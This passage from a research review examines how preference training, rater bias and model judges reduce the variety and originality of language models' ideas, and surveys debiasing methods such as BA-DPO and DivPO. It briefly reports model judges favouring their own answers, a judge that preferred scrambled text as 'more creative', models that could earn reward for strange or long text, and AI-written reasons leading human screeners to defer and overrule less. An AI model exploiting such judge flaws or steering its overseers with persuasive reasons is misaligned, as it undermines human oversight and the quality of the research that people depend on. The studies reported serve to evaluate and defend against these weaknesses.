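Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers and was worth losing. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the correct answers on six tasks that a program could check. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety was among correct answers. In mathematics, between 57% and 64% remained, and on one programming test less than 10% did. Dividing up the loss in research ideas this way would require first knowing which ideas are good.

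The results for stories are more relevant to ideas. The 16 stories that the base model wrote for a prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet a model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think also used a wider range of word sequences than the base model, so its wording could seem fresh even as its stories became more alike. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Its training had not rewarded creative writing, so there was little pressure on its stories to change.

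All these figures depend on the sampling temperature, which Karouzos and colleagues set to 0.6 throughout, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. This setting raises the probability of each possible next token to the power of 1/0.6, about 1.67, before rescaling. This is the same kind of sharpening as γ, applied one token at a time, so all the models gave less varied answers than they could have.

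### Fine-tuning can also add too much variety

A model can be more varied than the people it imitates. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares their variety by dividing the probability that two of the model's answers to the same prompt match by the same probability for people. A ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much.

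On three large opinion surveys, three of four small language models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Fine-tuning on people's answers brought all four models' ratios close to 1. On programming problems, where the measure was the average similarity of two solutions, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 whether they began above or below it. The paper also proves that the model's and the target's matching probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the probabilities can be at most ten percentage points apart.

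These results weaken the claim that fine-tuning inevitably narrows a model, but they don't contradict the calculations about biased rewards, because the models learned to imitate a varied set of human answers and weren't rewarded for the answers that raters preferred. A model that matches people's variety will also repeat their ordinary ideas as often as they do.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that preference training isn't what gives AI text its recognizable style. Mahapatra compared how often models and people used 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". A base model overused "delve into" the most, at about 178 times the human rate.

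Mahapatra found no significant difference in overall style between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, but the study compared only four pairs. Average overuse of the 24 features rose in three pairs, in one case from about 8 to 105 times the human rate. With so few features and such uneven results, the test could easily have missed a real effect. It is also weak evidence about ideas, since a model can present the same proposal with or without headings.

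### Causes other than typicality bias

A chat template is the fixed set of markers that show an assistant where each message begins and ends. Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite evidence that rigid templates reduce variety, and Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for the same effect. Comparing a base model given plain text with an assistant given a template therefore varies the input format as well as the training.

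Optimization can also make a model almost always propose an idea that only a slight majority of raters prefer. Suppose 55% of raters prefer idea A to idea B for reasons unrelated to typicality or feasibility, and the reference model proposes both equally often. The reward gap is ln(55/45), about 0.20. The optimal model then proposes A in 88% of cases when β is 0.1 and in 98% when β is 0.05.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. This fits the example, where the best strategy without a penalty is always to give the highest-scoring answer. Olmo's RL-Zero, however, kept 93% of its variety without a KL penalty. Its training may have stopped far from the optimum, since it solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first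 attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested what happens when every training signal favours the same kind of answer. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained three models towards one side, using SFT on all three, DPO on one and RLHF on another. The favoured side came to dominate with every method, including on new topics and in free-form answers.

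The models also got worse at giving the other side's answer when the prompt asked for it. In most failures, they could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested value. If the same happened with ideas, a model trained to favour feasible ones might struggle to produce original ones even on request. But choosing between two supplied answers is much simpler than inventing a research proposal, and Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training signal one-sided.

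Even random preferences can move a model away from the way people write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained two models on answers that users had voted on at question-and-answer websites. They weighted all answers to a question equally, gave more weight to popular answers, gave more weight to unpopular ones, or shuffled the uneven weights at random. With any of the uneven weightings, the models assigned lower probability to unseen human answers than they did with equal weights. Random weights lowered this probability at least as much as real preferences did, and didn't help the models predict what people liked.

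Developers therefore can't infer typicality bias from a loss of variety after preference training. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same comparisons, removing the estimated typicality term from one model's reward and keeping everything else the same. Any difference in variety would be much better evidence of the bias.

### Repeated rounds of selection

Developers often train a new model partly on an older model's best outputs. The three jokes show how quickly a rare answer could disappear if raters shared a typicality bias. Suppose each trained model becomes the reference for the next round, and β equals α throughout. The result depends on whether the raters' sense of what is familiar changes too:

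| Round | Share of joke C if the raters' taste stays fixed | Share of joke C if their taste follows the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.06% |

If raters' taste stays fixed, the exponent on the original probabilities rises by one each round, from 2 to 3 and then 4. If raters get used to each new model's writing, the exponent doubles each round, from 2 to 4 and then 8. People who read a lot of AI text might grow familiar with it, but there's no reason to expect their taste to follow each new model this closely.

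In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied repeated selection more generally, using a bell curve to represent each generation's outputs. In every round, they drew samples from the latest curve, kept those closest to a fixed target, and fitted a new curve to the original data and all the samples kept so far.

Keeping the old data protects variety if there is no selection. With 200 new samples per round, the expected variance then settles at about 99% of its original value, according to a formula cited in the paper. When outputs were selected, the variance shrank towards zero even though the original data stayed in the training set. It fell quickly at first and then more slowly, while the average moved to the target. Outputs far from the target became extremely rare.

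Qiao and colleagues had in mind hospitals and banks that check artificial data against small local samples, so their selector isn't a human rater. Their proof also assumes a single ideal output and a starting point fairly close to it. Raters who like several very different kinds of ideas might preserve more variety. If the target were itself an original idea, selection would make the outputs more original on average but also more alike.

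### Idea generators trained on novelty and feasibility

All this evidence concerns variety or simplified choices. Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) tested more directly how rewards change research ideas in *LDC*. They fine-tuned language models on 1,000 pairs, each a machine-learning paper and the main idea of a later paper that built on it. They then trained separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, using papers submitted to two conferences.

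Conference reviewers supplied some of the novelty labels, and the language model Llama 3 generated the rest, along with all the feasibility and effectiveness labels. It based the feasibility labels partly on dataset size, model complexity and the reviewers' comments. The resulting reward models agreed fairly well with experts on 90 new ideas (a correlation of 0.83 for feasibility and 0.74 for novelty).

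Reinforcement learning also trained a "controller" for each quality, a set of extra parameters that shifts the model's internal calculations in one direction. Users can turn each controller up or down while the model writes. GPT-4 then looked up related papers and scored the ideas from 1 to 10:

| Llama 3 8B after reinforcement learning | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controllers | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
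| Novelty controller | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Feasibility controller | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| All three, at constant strength | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| All three, with strength varying by sentence | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Rewarding one quality lowered the other. The feasibility controller, for example, raised feasibility by 1.1 points and lowered novelty by 0.3. But both scores were higher with all three controllers on than with none, so Li and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that the trade-off is "inevitable" at these levels. A model that produces mediocre ideas can apparently improve on both qualities before a gain in one requires a loss in the other.

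The trade-off between novelty and feasibility became clearer at higher strengths of the novelty controller. Raising the strength from 1 to 4 increased novelty from 6.4 to 7.3 and lowered feasibility from 6.1 to 4.9. Between strengths 1 and 2, feasibility fell while novelty stayed the same.

Experts confirmed part of the result. Fifteen researchers rated ideas based on 30 papers, with three researchers per idea. They gave the version with varying controllers 5.7 for novelty and 6.4 for feasibility, and the version without controllers 5.2 and 5.7. However, they spent only about three minutes on each evaluation, compared with half an hour for Si and colleagues' reviewers. They also agreed much less about novelty than about feasibility.

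The experts also rated Llama 2's ideas as more novel after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone (4.9 against 4.2), even without controllers. Training on rewards therefore doesn't necessarily make individual ideas less original. These scores are averages of ratings for individual ideas, so they don't show whether the ideas became more alike.

### From raters' weights to trained ideas

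Li and colleagues also explain why they trained the controllers separately instead of combining the rewards into one. In their example, feasibility pulls the model's parameters in the direction [1, 0], effectiveness in the direction [0, 1] and novelty in the direction [−1, 0]. A weighted sum of the three gives

[feasibility weight − novelty weight, effectiveness weight]

With equal weights, the first number is zero, so feasibility and novelty cancel out and the update moves the model only toward effectiveness. With weights of 0.5 for feasibility, 0.3 for effectiveness and 0.2 for novelty, the update is [0.3, 0.3] and moves the model away from novelty, even though novelty has a positive weight. Raters who like originality but care more about feasibility could have this effect through a single preference label. The example assumes that feasibility and novelty are exact opposites, but the table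 suggests that they aren't always.

The controllers don't provide a direct test of this prediction because turning one up changes what a trained model writes, not the weights that shaped its training. The feasibility labels also came from Llama 3, so the experiment doesn't begin with a human preference for feasible ideas.

None of these training experiments measures human raters' preference for feasibility and then tests how it affects the ideas of a model trained on their choices. Researchers could do this by estimating how much weight raters give to feasibility and originality, then training one model on the raters' actual choices and another on the same pairs with the feasibility weight reduced. Other people would score both models' ideas for originality and feasibility without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers would also need to measure how similar each model's ideas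 were to one another, because a model could keep its variety while moving from original ideas to easy ones.

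## Model judges and human supervisors of AI research

Model judges replace some human raters in training and also sort ideas before people see them. In the Si study, for example, the system ranked its own ideas, so human reviewers never saw most of the ones it ranked low.

Developers use model judges mainly because people are slow and expensive. Kong and colleagues describe one automated research system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours and another that produces a paper for about $15. Reviewers in the Si study needed half an hour per proposal, so one person would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read 1,000 proposals.

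A fast model judge is useful only if its errors are tolerable, and the judges that Bao and colleagues tested agreed only weakly with scientists. A judge may have learned human raters' biases from preference data and may also have biases of its own.

### Do judges prefer predictable text?

In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges scored predictable text higher than human raters did, no matter who had written it. They offered this as an explanation for "self-preference", the tendency of judges to pick their own answers, since a model can easily predict its own writing.

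Some measured self-preference may just be guessing by a judge that is unsure which answer is better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with another model's equally bad answer, and had the judge choose again. If the judge picks the other model's bad answer just as often, it can't be favouring itself. In their reproductions of four earlier studies, this uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, favoured its own worse answers 39% of the time on one set of requests, but only 6.8 percentage points of that remained after the correction. This doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, because the other model's answer may have been just as predictable to the judge as its own.

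Tutone and colleagues had one large open model rate the same 200 stories as their human readers. For novelty, the readers gave the human stories an average of 3.03 out of 5 and the AI stories 3.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model gave the human stories 4.20 and the AI stories 4.90. It also gave every AI story a 5 for both originality and creativity. For the human stories, its surprise scores had almost no correlation with the readers' (0.01).

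The more predictable a story was to the judge, the higher it tended to score on all eleven scales, even surprise. But predictability may not be the reason. The AI stories came from models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the human ones came from Reddit users answering different prompts. If the judge scored the AI stories higher for their polish, and they were also more predictable, the same correlation would appear.

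### Following writers and judges through training

Researchers can't tell from fully trained models where a model judge's preferences come from. If preference training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make the same model favor predictable writing when it judges. A more original model would then get no higher ratings from that judge, and might get lower ones.

Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* in September 2026. They used two open model families with about 7 billion parameters each, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Both families have a base model, an SFT version and a DPO version, and OLMo-2 also has a final version with added reinforcement learning. Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made.

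The researchers measured a story's predictability by its average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, in nats. One more nat means the tokens were about 2.7 times less probable on average. They put the writing prompt before each story because otherwise the first few words are hard to predict, which makes short texts look original just for being short. Without the prompt, a "story" consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats.

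Training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured with OLMo-2's base model, which had no part in training Zephyr, Zephyr's SFT stories were 25% less surprising per token than its base model's stories, a fall in perplexity from about 8 to about 5. Measured with Zephyr's base model, OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising. As with Olmo 3's Think model, most of the change came with SFT, and DPO added nothing by this measure.

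The later stories were also more familiar to each family's trained model than to its base model. Familiarity increased from base to SFT to DPO for all ten prompts in both families. Part of this was due to general chatbot style, since the same stories also tended to be familiar to the other family's trained model.

Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't follow instructions, so the researchers showed each judge a pair, followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was better, and measured the probability of "A" and "B" as the next token. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They estimated how the judge's choice depended on the difference in predictability, holding length fixed.

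They also checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the original story at least 80% of the time.

| Judge | Change in the chance of picking a story, per nat less predictable | Prefers the intact story when asked which is "better" | Prefers the intact story when asked which is "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −5.7 points | 100% | 95% |
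| OLMo-2 SFT | −4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | +2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | +7.6 | 98% | 40% |

(The first column of numbers is for the question about the "better" story. A negative number means that the judge preferred predictable stories.)

If training had changed the models' judging along with their writing, the numbers in that column would have become clearly more negative. They hardly changed in OLMo-2 and increased in Zephyr. The two stories in a typical pair differed by only 0.3 to 0.45 nats, so no judge's estimated preference for the predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point.

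Ten prompts is a small sample, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how much growth they could have missed. The upper 95% bound was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs that differed more in predictability than 90% of the others.

These bounds apply only to how much training added to the preference, not to its total size. OLMo-2's base judge already favored predictable stories by about 2.3 points on an average pair, and the data don't rule out that training roughly doubled this preference.

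Human raters may well prefer typical text more strongly than these model judges do. The typicality estimate from HelpSteer, 0.57, implies that when a choice is otherwise close, people's chance of choosing an answer falls by about 14 percentage points for each nat by which it is less predictable. That is twice the effect for OLMo-2's final judge, and Zephyr's judges preferred less typical text. The comparison is rough because HelpSteer contains chatbot answers instead of stories and the two studies measured predictability with different models. Still, it gives little reason to think that small judges like these exaggerate the human bias.

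### Less predictable stories were often worse

In the main experiment, the two stories in every pair came from different training stages, and stories from later stages were more predictable. This made it hard to distinguish a judge's preference for less predictable stories from a dislike of stories from later stages. When the researchers adjusted for stage, some of the OLMo-2 estimates changed sign, so they make no claim about the direction of the judges' preference.

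A cleaner test needs stories by one model that differ in predictability but not in quality. The researchers tried three ways of getting them from Zephyr's final model. Asking for an improbable story produced stories about apocalypses and hidden rooms that were no less predictable than usual. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories 0.77 nats less predictable, and choosing the less predictable of several ordinary stories gave a difference of about 0.18 nats.

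But some of these stories were incoherent. In one high-temperature story, a river appears on a map, hasn't existed for centuries, and then turns out to have been erased. The two researchers scored eight pairs for coherence without knowing which story was which, and picked the more predictable story as better in six. They did not run the judges on these pairs because a judge might have been right to prefer the predictable story.

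The typicality test on human raters has the same problem, because equal correctness didn't guarantee equal quality. Tutone and colleagues' judge is harder to defend this way, because their human readers saw little difference between stories that it scored very differently.

### When "more creative" stops working as a question

All seven judges could tell a story from scrambled words when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models still could, but all five trained judges failed. Four of the five mostly answered "A" whichever version came first. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

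Changing the word "creative" to "better" fixed this, but putting the question in the models' usual chat format did not. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that Zephyr's SFT judge treats "creative" as "unusual" without requiring that the text make sense, so words in random order could qualify.

The trained judges still gave varied answers about real stories, so their failure on scrambled text doesn't mean that all their creativity judgments were random. But some were poor. For example, given a prompt about a red light, Zephyr's SFT judge confidently preferred a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153". Training also made both model families more likely to choose the longer story when asked about creativity.

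For a developer who wants original ideas, this is a more immediate problem than a slight preference for predictable text. A model trained on such a judge's preferences could earn reward for writing strange or long text. Much larger judges may not have this problem, but the study didn't test any.

### Judging the novelty of research ideas

Model judges tend to avoid extreme scores when rating research ideas. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) used a benchmark of 1,381 machine-learning ideas, each with related papers and a human novelty score from 1 to 5. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored the test ideas. Most of their scores were near the middle, and five of the six models never correctly gave an idea a 1 or a 5.

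The models' written explanations were much better than their scores, and mentioned 61% to 70% of the novel aspects that the experts had named. Schopf and colleagues argue that the models have more information about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect. Their evidence is a simple classifier, trained on the internal activations of smaller open models, that predicted the human scores better than the models' own answers did. However, the classifier learned from human scores, so it could also learn how often people use each number. It may have corrected the models' use of the scale without finding any extra information about novelty.

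A judge that fails to recognize novelty and gives every idea a middling novelty score can appear to prefer feasible ideas, even without such a preference. Suppose one idea deserves 5 for novelty and 3 for feasibility, and another deserves 2 and 4. With equal weights, the first should win by 8 to 6. If the judge gives both ideas a 3 for novelty, the second wins by 7 to 6.

Judges may also give different answers when the question changes slightly. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected machine-learning conference submissions whose reviewers had clearly praised or disputed their originality. They paired the praised ideas either with disputed ones or with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated when given only a topic.

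One version of the prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another just asked which idea was novel. On the pairs with generated ideas, GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two prompts in 55.8% of cases. Its accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower when the prompt didn't mention reviewers, which put it below 50%. Mentioning reviewers may lead a model to predict what experts would say instead of responding to how new the text sounds, though the study didn't test that explanation.

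The accuracy figures depend on the assumption that every generated idea was less novel than the praised paper it was paired with. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, most of which the strongest judge had got wrong, and agreed with the assumption every time. The changes of verdict don't depend on the assumption, because two opposite answers about the same pair can't both be right.

Giving judges related papers to read helped less than one might expect. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ones. Retrieval also caused the reverse error when a judge saw nothing similar among the retrieved papers and called a familiar combination new. More reasoning didn't reliably help either.

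Claims that one idea generator is more original than another can depend on the prompt. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared stronger and weaker models from the same family, changing only the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average.

### Ideas that only sound new

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) checked a judge's scores against what researchers later published. Llama 3.3 generated 200 AI research ideas. For half of them, it could look up papers from before June 2023, and for the rest it had only a topic. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches and scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of its best match. Ideas without a match scored zero.

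Of the ideas based on earlier papers, 81% had a match, compared with 42% of the others. But the judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall score (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10) and rated the less successful group as more novel. Among the ideas based on papers, those with higher novelty scores tended to have less impact later (a correlation of −0.29), and those with higher feasibility scores tended to have more (0.25).

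Jiang concludes that judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. A game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several AI agents may be one such idea. It scored 8 out of 10 but matched nothing, and Jiang considers it too broad to be a publishable contribution.

But the correlation is weak evidence for this, because the outcome measure penalizes originality. An idea that nobody else has in the next 30 months scores zero, however good it is, so even a perfect judge of novelty could show a negative correlation. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue revolutionary ideas.

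Llama 3.3's training data extended to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. It may have reproduced some of that period's papers from memory, and those ideas would score well without being good predictions.

Gupta and Pruthi looked for copied methods by comparing ideas with earlier work, so their result is better evidence than Jiang's that evaluators mistake apparent novelty for real novelty. Jiang's result mainly shows that what a judge considers novel can be quite different from what researchers in the field later find interesting.

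### Two ways to waste twenty tests

A person who supervises AI research often has to decide which proposals to test. They may reject a sound proposal because it is unfamiliar, or approve a weak one because it is persuasive. Kong and colleagues give several reasons why weak AI-generated research is easy to approve. For example, its code can run but implement the wrong algorithm, and a fluent paper can hide unsupported claims.

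Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 proposals can be tested. If all were tested, 100 would work and 900 wouldn't. In both groups, one proposal in five takes an unfamiliar approach. A success with a familiar approach is worth 1 unit, and a success with an unfamiliar approach is worth 10, perhaps because it opens up further work.

A careful supervisor approves 80% of the sound proposals and 10% of the weak ones, then picks 20 of the approved proposals at random. A conservative supervisor does the same but rejects every unfamiliar proposal. A credulous supervisor approves 80% of the sound proposals and 20% of the weak ones.

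| Supervisor | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved | Successes in 20 tests | Unfamiliar successes | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 90 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 26.4 |
| Conservative | 64 | 72 | 9.4 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Credulous | 80 | 180 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 17.2 |

(The last three columns are averages over many draws.)

The conservative supervisor loses almost two thirds of the benefit but has the same success rate as the careful one. Someone who looks only at test results would have no reason to suspect a problem, because the rejected proposals are never tested. The credulous supervisor's mistakes are much easier to notice because they show up as failed tests.

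Whether conservatism or credulity is the worse error depends on how much an unfamiliar success is worth. In this example, the conservative supervisor does worse only if an unfamiliar success is worth more than about 3.6 familiar ones.

Human reviewers seem to show both biases. Those in the Boudreau grant competition were more like the conservative supervisor, and those in the Si study were more like the credulous one.

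### Advice from a model

Supervisors who can't read everything may ask a model for a recommendation and make the final decision themselves. This is supposed to combine the model's speed with human judgement. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.

In one study, 228 people made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. One group worked without AI, another saw only the AI's recommendation, and a third also read its written reasons. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, and the effect was strongest when it recommended rejection.

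Both groups with AI did better than the people working alone, so following the advice wasn't generally a mistake. But people complied more when the recommendation came with written reasons than when it came alone, and their decisions were no better. They seem to have followed reasons that were persuasive and consistent across criteria, and a fluent model can write such reasons as easily for a wrong recommendation as for a right one.

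According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a later paper by the same team found that people who read the AI's reasons paid less attention to the submissions and were less likely to overrule the AI, even when overruling it would have improved the decision. They became no better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people completely. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on this work, found that the AI's reasons influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

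For original ideas, it matters most which proposals the AI persuades people to reject. Lane and colleagues cautiously report some evidence that written reasons may lead people to reject more unconventional solutions with high potential. In the example with 1,000 proposals, suppose the AI's reasons persuade the careful supervisor to reject half of the 16 unfamiliar sound proposals and change nothing else. The number of successes falls only from 9.4 to 8.9, but the total benefit falls by about a third, to 17.8.

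A screening model could also preserve a panel's habits. *Innovating with Generative AI* points out that a model trained on a panel's past decisions learns criteria the panel may never have stated or agreed to. If the panel used to reject unfamiliar proposals, the model may recommend rejecting them too, and it can generate a convincing reason each time.

### Reviews that editors prefer

A model may write a better review than a person and still steer research towards conventional ideas. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with reviews by Claude Opus. The human reviewers were well paid by the service they worked for, and King had expected the comparison to justify using them.

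GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs, a small sample, and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The editors' judgment matters more because a model judge might favour another model's style.

The editors assessed the reviews, but nobody checked whether following the reviews would lead a journal to publish better papers. A review can be thorough about methods, figures and sources and still discourage an unusual argument. King and Worthington worry that AI reviews could push papers towards "homogenous arguments and conclusions". Testing this would require checking whether AI reviewers judge original papers more harshly than human reviewers do, which their comparison didn't do.

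### Forecasts with a known outcome

A supervisor's judgement is easier to assess when the idea later succeeds or fails in public. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a working paper by Felipe Csaszar and colleagues that used 30 technology ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Several models, 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBA training predicted which of two ventures would raise more money before the results were known. The ventures had launched after the models' training data ended.

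The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered nearly four in five pairs correctly, while the best human forecasters ordered about three in five correctly. Combined human and AI predictions were less accurate than the AI's predictions alone. Csaszar attributes this to inconsistency in the human predictions, which added noise to the AI's better forecasts.

The experiment is good evidence that a model judge can predict demand from a description, and it weakens the assumption that adding a person always improves a decision. But supervision differs from combining forecasts, because a supervisor can accept most recommendations and step in only when they know something the model doesn't, such as that a laboratory has already tried the method. The experiment doesn't show how well people do that.

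It also did not test originality or feasibility directly. Backers may pay more for a familiar product than for an original one, and a model that predicts this correctly will rank the familiar product higher. All 30 ventures had already reached Kickstarter, so the results do not cover ideas that founders had dropped as impractical.

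## Ways to reduce the bias

Developers can counter rater bias at several points, from choosing the question that raters answer to setting the reward for an idea that someone has tried out. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on stories, chatbot answers or short creativity tasks, so there is less evidence that they work for research ideas.

### Asking raters a better question

The simplest remedy is to ask raters about originality. Telling students to look for creative ideas changed what they chose, and a similar approach seems to work in training. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests, such as finding new uses for an object or proposing a hypothesis, with each response rated for creativity by at least two people. They made 42,058 pairs from the English responses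 and treated the response with the higher creativity score as the preferred one.

After ordinary DPO on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, beat GPT-4o and two other commercial models on automated measures of novelty, variety and surprise. The wording of the rating question may explain much of this result, but the small model had also been trained on the same kinds of test, which gave it an advantage.

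Ismayilzada and colleagues kept only responses whose raters fully agreed on the creativity score, and they acknowledge that this can hide real disagreement. If people disagree more about novel ideas, the filter may remove those ideas in particular.

A single creativity score doesn't show how much a rater cared about feasibility. Separate scales for originality and feasibility address raters' preference for feasible ideas most directly, because the developer then chooses how much weight each quality gets. Li and colleagues trained an idea generator on separate rewards, and it improved on both qualities at once. This is encouraging, although a language model had supplied most of the labels.

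Developers can also record how strongly a rater prefers an idea. Song describes MMPO, a method that replaces the usual win-or-lose label with a graded target. One natural target is the Bradley–Terry probability for the gap between the rater's two scores. In the earlier example of ten raters, such targets would give the novel idea a small reward lead, although it lost when only each rater's choice counted. Graded targets can't correct an error that all the raters share.

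### Subtracting a declared bias

If raters share a bias, a developer can try to estimate it and keep it out of the trained model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this by adding one term to the DPO objective. Training minimizes

loss = −average of ln σ(u + b)

u = β × ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β × ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

b = θ_k × (d(chosen) − d(rejected))

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, π is the trained model's probability for an answer, and π_ref is the reference model's. The number d is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k is how much rater k favours that attribute. Training estimates the θ values together with the model, and if they are all zero, the method is ordinary DPO.

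Suppose the attribute is "needs only equipment the laboratory already has". Raters compare 100 pairs of equally good ideas, each with a cheap idea that has the attribute and an expensive one that doesn't, and choose the cheap idea 70 times. Ordinary DPO starts by giving every comparison the same weight, so 70 comparisons push the model towards cheap ideas and 30 push it away. With θ at 0.85, each comparison won by a cheap idea has a weight of 0.3 and each one won by an expensive idea has a weight of 0.7. The total weights are then equal (70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7), so the model's tendency to produce cheap ideas doesn't change.

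Ferrara and colleagues first tested BA-DPO on a bias they had planted. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured certain names. The smaller of their two main models signed with women's names half the time before training, 96% of the time after DPO, and about 55% of the time after BA-DPO. Across gender and race in both models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift DPO had caused.

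The next test used real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Removing all of it might have been wrong, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked whether the model predicted raters' choices more accurately when the two answers differed in length. Its accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on those pairs with DPO, and at most 2 points higher with BA-DPO. An older correction designed only for length removed more of the increase but left the model favouring the shorter answer in those pairs.

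### Who decides what counts as bias

The votes can't show whether an attribute makes answers better or whether all the raters are biased towards it, because both would produce the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove this and conclude that someone has to decide how often the trained model's answers should have the attribute. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate. In the length experiment, the reference model was trained on the answers that most raters preferred, so its answers may already have been too long.

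BA-DPO also corrects only the biases that someone has specified, and correcting one bias can make another worse. For example, the older length correction, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with special formatting to 70%, higher than after DPO.

Typicality bias would be the easiest of the three errors to declare, because a program can calculate how predictable an answer is and the method accepts attributes measured on a continuous scale. Feasibility would need its own ratings, and removing the whole preference for it would also remove raters' good reasons for wanting ideas that someone can carry out. Mistaken novelty would be the hardest, because nobody can tell whether an idea only sounds new without searching earlier work. These are guesses, as the experiments covered only names, length and formatting.

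### Preferring rare answers that are good enough

Another approach changes which answers the model learns from. When developers use a reward model to make DPO pairs, they usually contrast the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, which instead contrasts the rarest of the good answers with the most ordinary of the bad ones.

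A setting called ρ controls which answers can be preferred or rejected, based on their reward scores. Suppose a model writes many answers to a prompt, the scores run from 0 to 10, and ρ is 30%. Answers that score 7 or more can be preferred, and answers that score 3 or less can be rejected. The program then picks one answer from each group, for example the one with the lowest probability under the model from the high-scoring group and the one with the highest probability from the low-scoring group. The model is then trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

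Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent random people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. On average, 24% of the names, cities and occupations it gave were distinct. That share fell to 9% after training with DPO and rose to 54% after training with DivPO. Both methods generated new preference pairs throughout training. The abstract describes the DivPO results as 45.6% more diverse, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points between the two methods, and DivPO's share is more than six times DPO's. Inventing a random person is an easy case, however, because almost any valid answer is as good as any other.

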